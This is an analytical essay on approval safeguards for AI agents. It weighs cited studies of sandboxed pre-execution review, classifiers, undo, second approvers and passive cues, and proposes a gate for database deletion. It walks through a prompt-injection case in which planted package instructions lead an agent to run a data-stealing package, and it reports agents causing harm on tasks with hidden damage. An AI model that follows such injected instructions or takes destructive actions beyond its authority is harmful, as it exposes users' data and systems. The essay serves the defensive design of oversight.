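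A classifier that only reads commands also can't observe their effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with no network access, and gives an AI reviewer a short report of the effects. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

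In one test, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate` to update a database. The command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. Restating `make migrate` wouldn't have helped, because the user had requested that exact command.

A test of Caper used 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless version that looked the same. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions, while the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of them when it couldn't see the effects. Decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, but no person had to wait at a prompt.

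With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. But the researchers used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure the version that Anthropic's customers use. They also built the tasks themselves, and none included an attacker who knew how Caper worked and tried to evade it.

Hossain and colleagues tested another automatic check, which tracks where an agent's files came from and compares each action with the user's restrictions. In 120 runs with malicious content, it cut harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When the check had incomplete records and blocked every uncertain action, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

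### Fuller prompts and whole plans

Better displays also take time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the consequence display reduced approval of bad requests by 31 percentage points but added 17 seconds to the median decision. If one request in 1,000 were bad, reviewers would spend about 15 extra hours for each additional bad request they caught.

People who saw that display also refused seven more of 120 harmless requests than people with the conventional prompt, though the difference could easily be due to chance. At that rate, they would refuse about 190 good actions for each extra bad one they stopped. When bad actions are rare, even a small rise in wrong refusals can outweigh the benefit.

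Approving a whole plan spreads the reading time over many steps. If a user spends a minute on a plan with 40 steps, that's 1.5 seconds per step. Wang and colleagues describe ACE, a research system that replaces prompts for individual steps with one decision about the plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve the plan and later the finished code.

A user can catch a wrong target in a plan only if the plan names the target. "Delete the old orders database" sounds right even if the agent later chooses "orders-active". The agent could look up the exact name before presenting the plan, and the gate could have the user restate that name.

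Checks partway through a task can also save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that schedules checks to minimize the total time spent confirming, finding and correcting errors, and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, its schedule reduced task time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. But the model assumes that people can fix errors by redoing steps. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet or a travel booking, but redoing steps can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

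### Undo, delay and a second approver

Being able to undo an action reduces L, but it doesn't help people catch more errors before the action runs. If the database service keeps deleted data for a week, deleting "orders-active" causes an outage but doesn't destroy the company's records.

However, somebody has to notice the problem in time. *Shall We Approve?* also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On the tasks with hidden damage, the agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 runs. Of the 36 runs where it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm.

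Some effects also cannot be reversed. On a broader set of 682 tasks, some of which involved leaked passwords or other credentials, harm remained in slightly more tasks with YoloFS than with no approval at all (21.2% compared with 19.7%). Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to leaked credentials, which nobody can recall once an agent has sent them. That explains why undo failed to help, but not why harm would rise. The difference is about ten tasks and may be chance.

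Delaying an action gives people time to object. A company can wait a day before deleting an archive, but not before shutting down a server that is leaking customer data. A delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the request in the meantime. For a deletion, cutting off access first is better than only waiting, because anyone who still uses the data will notice.

A second approver can catch mistakes that the first one can't, because they may know something the first doesn't, such as that the finance team still uses the archive. But a second approval takes much longer than a restatement. Suppose one request in 1,000 has an error that would otherwise get through, and the second approver spends 90 seconds on each request and catches half of these errors. Each catch then takes 50 hours, not counting the time the first person spends waiting. No one appears to have measured how many agent errors a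 second approver catches, and two people may each assume that the other has checked carefully.

### Patient photographs and other passive cues

Some cues help people notice errors without asking them to do anything. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined orders in a Boston emergency department from mid-2017 to mid-2019. The patient's photograph appeared on screen for 23% of them. The researchers counted likely wrong-patient orders with the same retract-and-reorder measure as the Montefiore trial:

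| | No photograph | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,962,400 | 596,346 |
| Wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders | 186 | 133 |

The odds of an error were 28% lower with a photograph, or 43% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and working conditions. The sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians made fewer errors with these patients, perhaps because they paid more attention. This would have made photographs look less effective than they were, so it can't explain the benefit.

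Other differences between the two groups might explain some of the gap in the table, and the trend over time suggests that photographs had a smaller effect. After the hospital began a campaign to photograph more patients, the share of orders with a photograph rose by 2.16 percentage points a month. If photographs caused the whole gap, errors should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 orders each month, but the reported fall was 0.19. The study is therefore stronger evidence that photographs reduce errors than it is of the size of the reduction.

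The hospital spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories for taking the pictures, and expected to spend about $1,000 a year on maintenance and replacements. Staff needed time to take the pictures, but clinicians did nothing extra when placing orders.

An approval prompt could have a similar cue. Next to "orders-active", it might show "1,204 orders today, last used 3 seconds ago" in red. This would take almost no time to read and would also help users who can't remember the right name. But people may learn to ignore it, and unlike a software comparison, it can't stop anyone who doesn't look.

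The following table compares the options for which it is possible to put a number on d, at one wrong action in 1,000:

| Safeguard | Extra errors caught | Human time per action | Human time per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 25% (assumed) | 6.6 seconds | 7.3 hours |
| Display of consequences | 31% (Hossain and colleagues) | 17 seconds | 15 hours |
| Second approver | 50% (assumed) | 90 seconds | 50 hours |
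| Classifier | 75% (Anthropic) | Almost none | Almost none |
| Passive cue | 28% (patient photographs) | Almost none | Almost none |

The percentages come from different tasks, and those in two rows are guesses, so they don't show which safeguard catches the most errors. The differences in human time are more reliable, and they are a reason to use automated review and passive cues first.

### Where human approval belongs

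AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends sorting actions by risk. Agents can read data freely, while deletions, financial transactions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. If nobody responds in time, the system should usually block the action.

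The break-even condition supports this approach, because only a large loss can justify much human time. There may also be few actions to review. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, restating the irreversible ones would take less than a minute, compared with 110 minutes for all of them. However, an AI model made these judgments, and some irreversible actions, such as sending a customer a routine email, rarely do much harm.

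AWS's guidance is less convincing for small changes. It suggests that even low-risk changes need one person's approval, which could bring back dozens of prompts in every coding session. AWS does allow lasting permission for routine operations, but only for a specific command or resource.

Anthropic would let its classifier make those routine decisions but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Deleting the live orders database is such a change, so Anthropic and AWS would both want a person involved.

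AWS and Anthropic differ more on what should decide which actions are risky. AWS wants fixed rules to have the final say, because malicious text could cause an AI model to judge a dangerous action safe. Anthropic relies on a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, or the agent's own explanations. Fixed rules are easier to predict, but a model can recognize dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. A fixed rule is the safer choice for a short list of very damaging actions, such as deleting a production database.

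Willison worries about dangerous commands that the classifier misses and, even more, about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package, "fetch-model-files", before testing, and that package secretly sends the user's data to an attacker.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its three latest models in auto mode. Willison still doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the attack in his example. A restatement requirement probably wouldn't stop it either, because the name looks harmless and a user who typed it correctly would still be approving the theft.

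He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This reduces L in the break-even condition for every error, including those that neither a person nor a classifier would catch. It is the best protection where it's practical, but some agents need dangerous permissions to do their work, such as permission to delete databases.

### A specification for the database example

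The following design is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It applies only to permanently deleting a production database. Automated review handles the agent's other actions.

1. A fixed rule recognizes the delete command and pauses the agent.
2. The gate says, "The agent wants to permanently delete a database. Which database do you want deleted?" It hides the agent's target, both in the prompt and in the activity log on screen.
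3. The user enters the database's full name from memory, their original request or the company's records. They can paste it, because the prompt doesn't show a name to copy.
4. An ordinary program, separate from the agent, compares the answer with the target in the command itself. It ignores spaces at the beginning and end but allows no other differences.
5. If the names match, the gate shows the full command, when someone last used the database, and whether a backup will remain. The user then clicks to delete or cancel.
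6. The database service cuts off access at once but keeps the data for seven days.

In the running example, the user enters "orders-archive", but the agent's command would delete "orders-active". The gate cancels the command and tells both the user and the agent that the names differ. It has no "Continue anyway" button. The agent can make a new proposal, which starts the process again. After a second mismatch, the request goes to a colleague who can see both names.

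If the user enters a name that matches no database, such as "orders-archve", the gate lets them correct it without revealing the agent's target. If nobody answers, the agent does not delete the database. If the command changes after the user answers, the user must answer again.

A user who doesn't remember the name can open a list of every database the agent could delete, with the agent's choice left unmarked. The list shows when someone last used each database and sorts them by that date, which keeps "orders-active" and "orders-archive" well apart.

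A user who can't type or speak chooses from the same list with their usual equipment, such as an eye tracker or a switch. The program compares their choice in the same way, so they don't need a colleague to approve the deletion. The gate sets no time limit on the choice. A screen reader can read out each name with its date of last use, since "active" and "archive" are easy to mishear.
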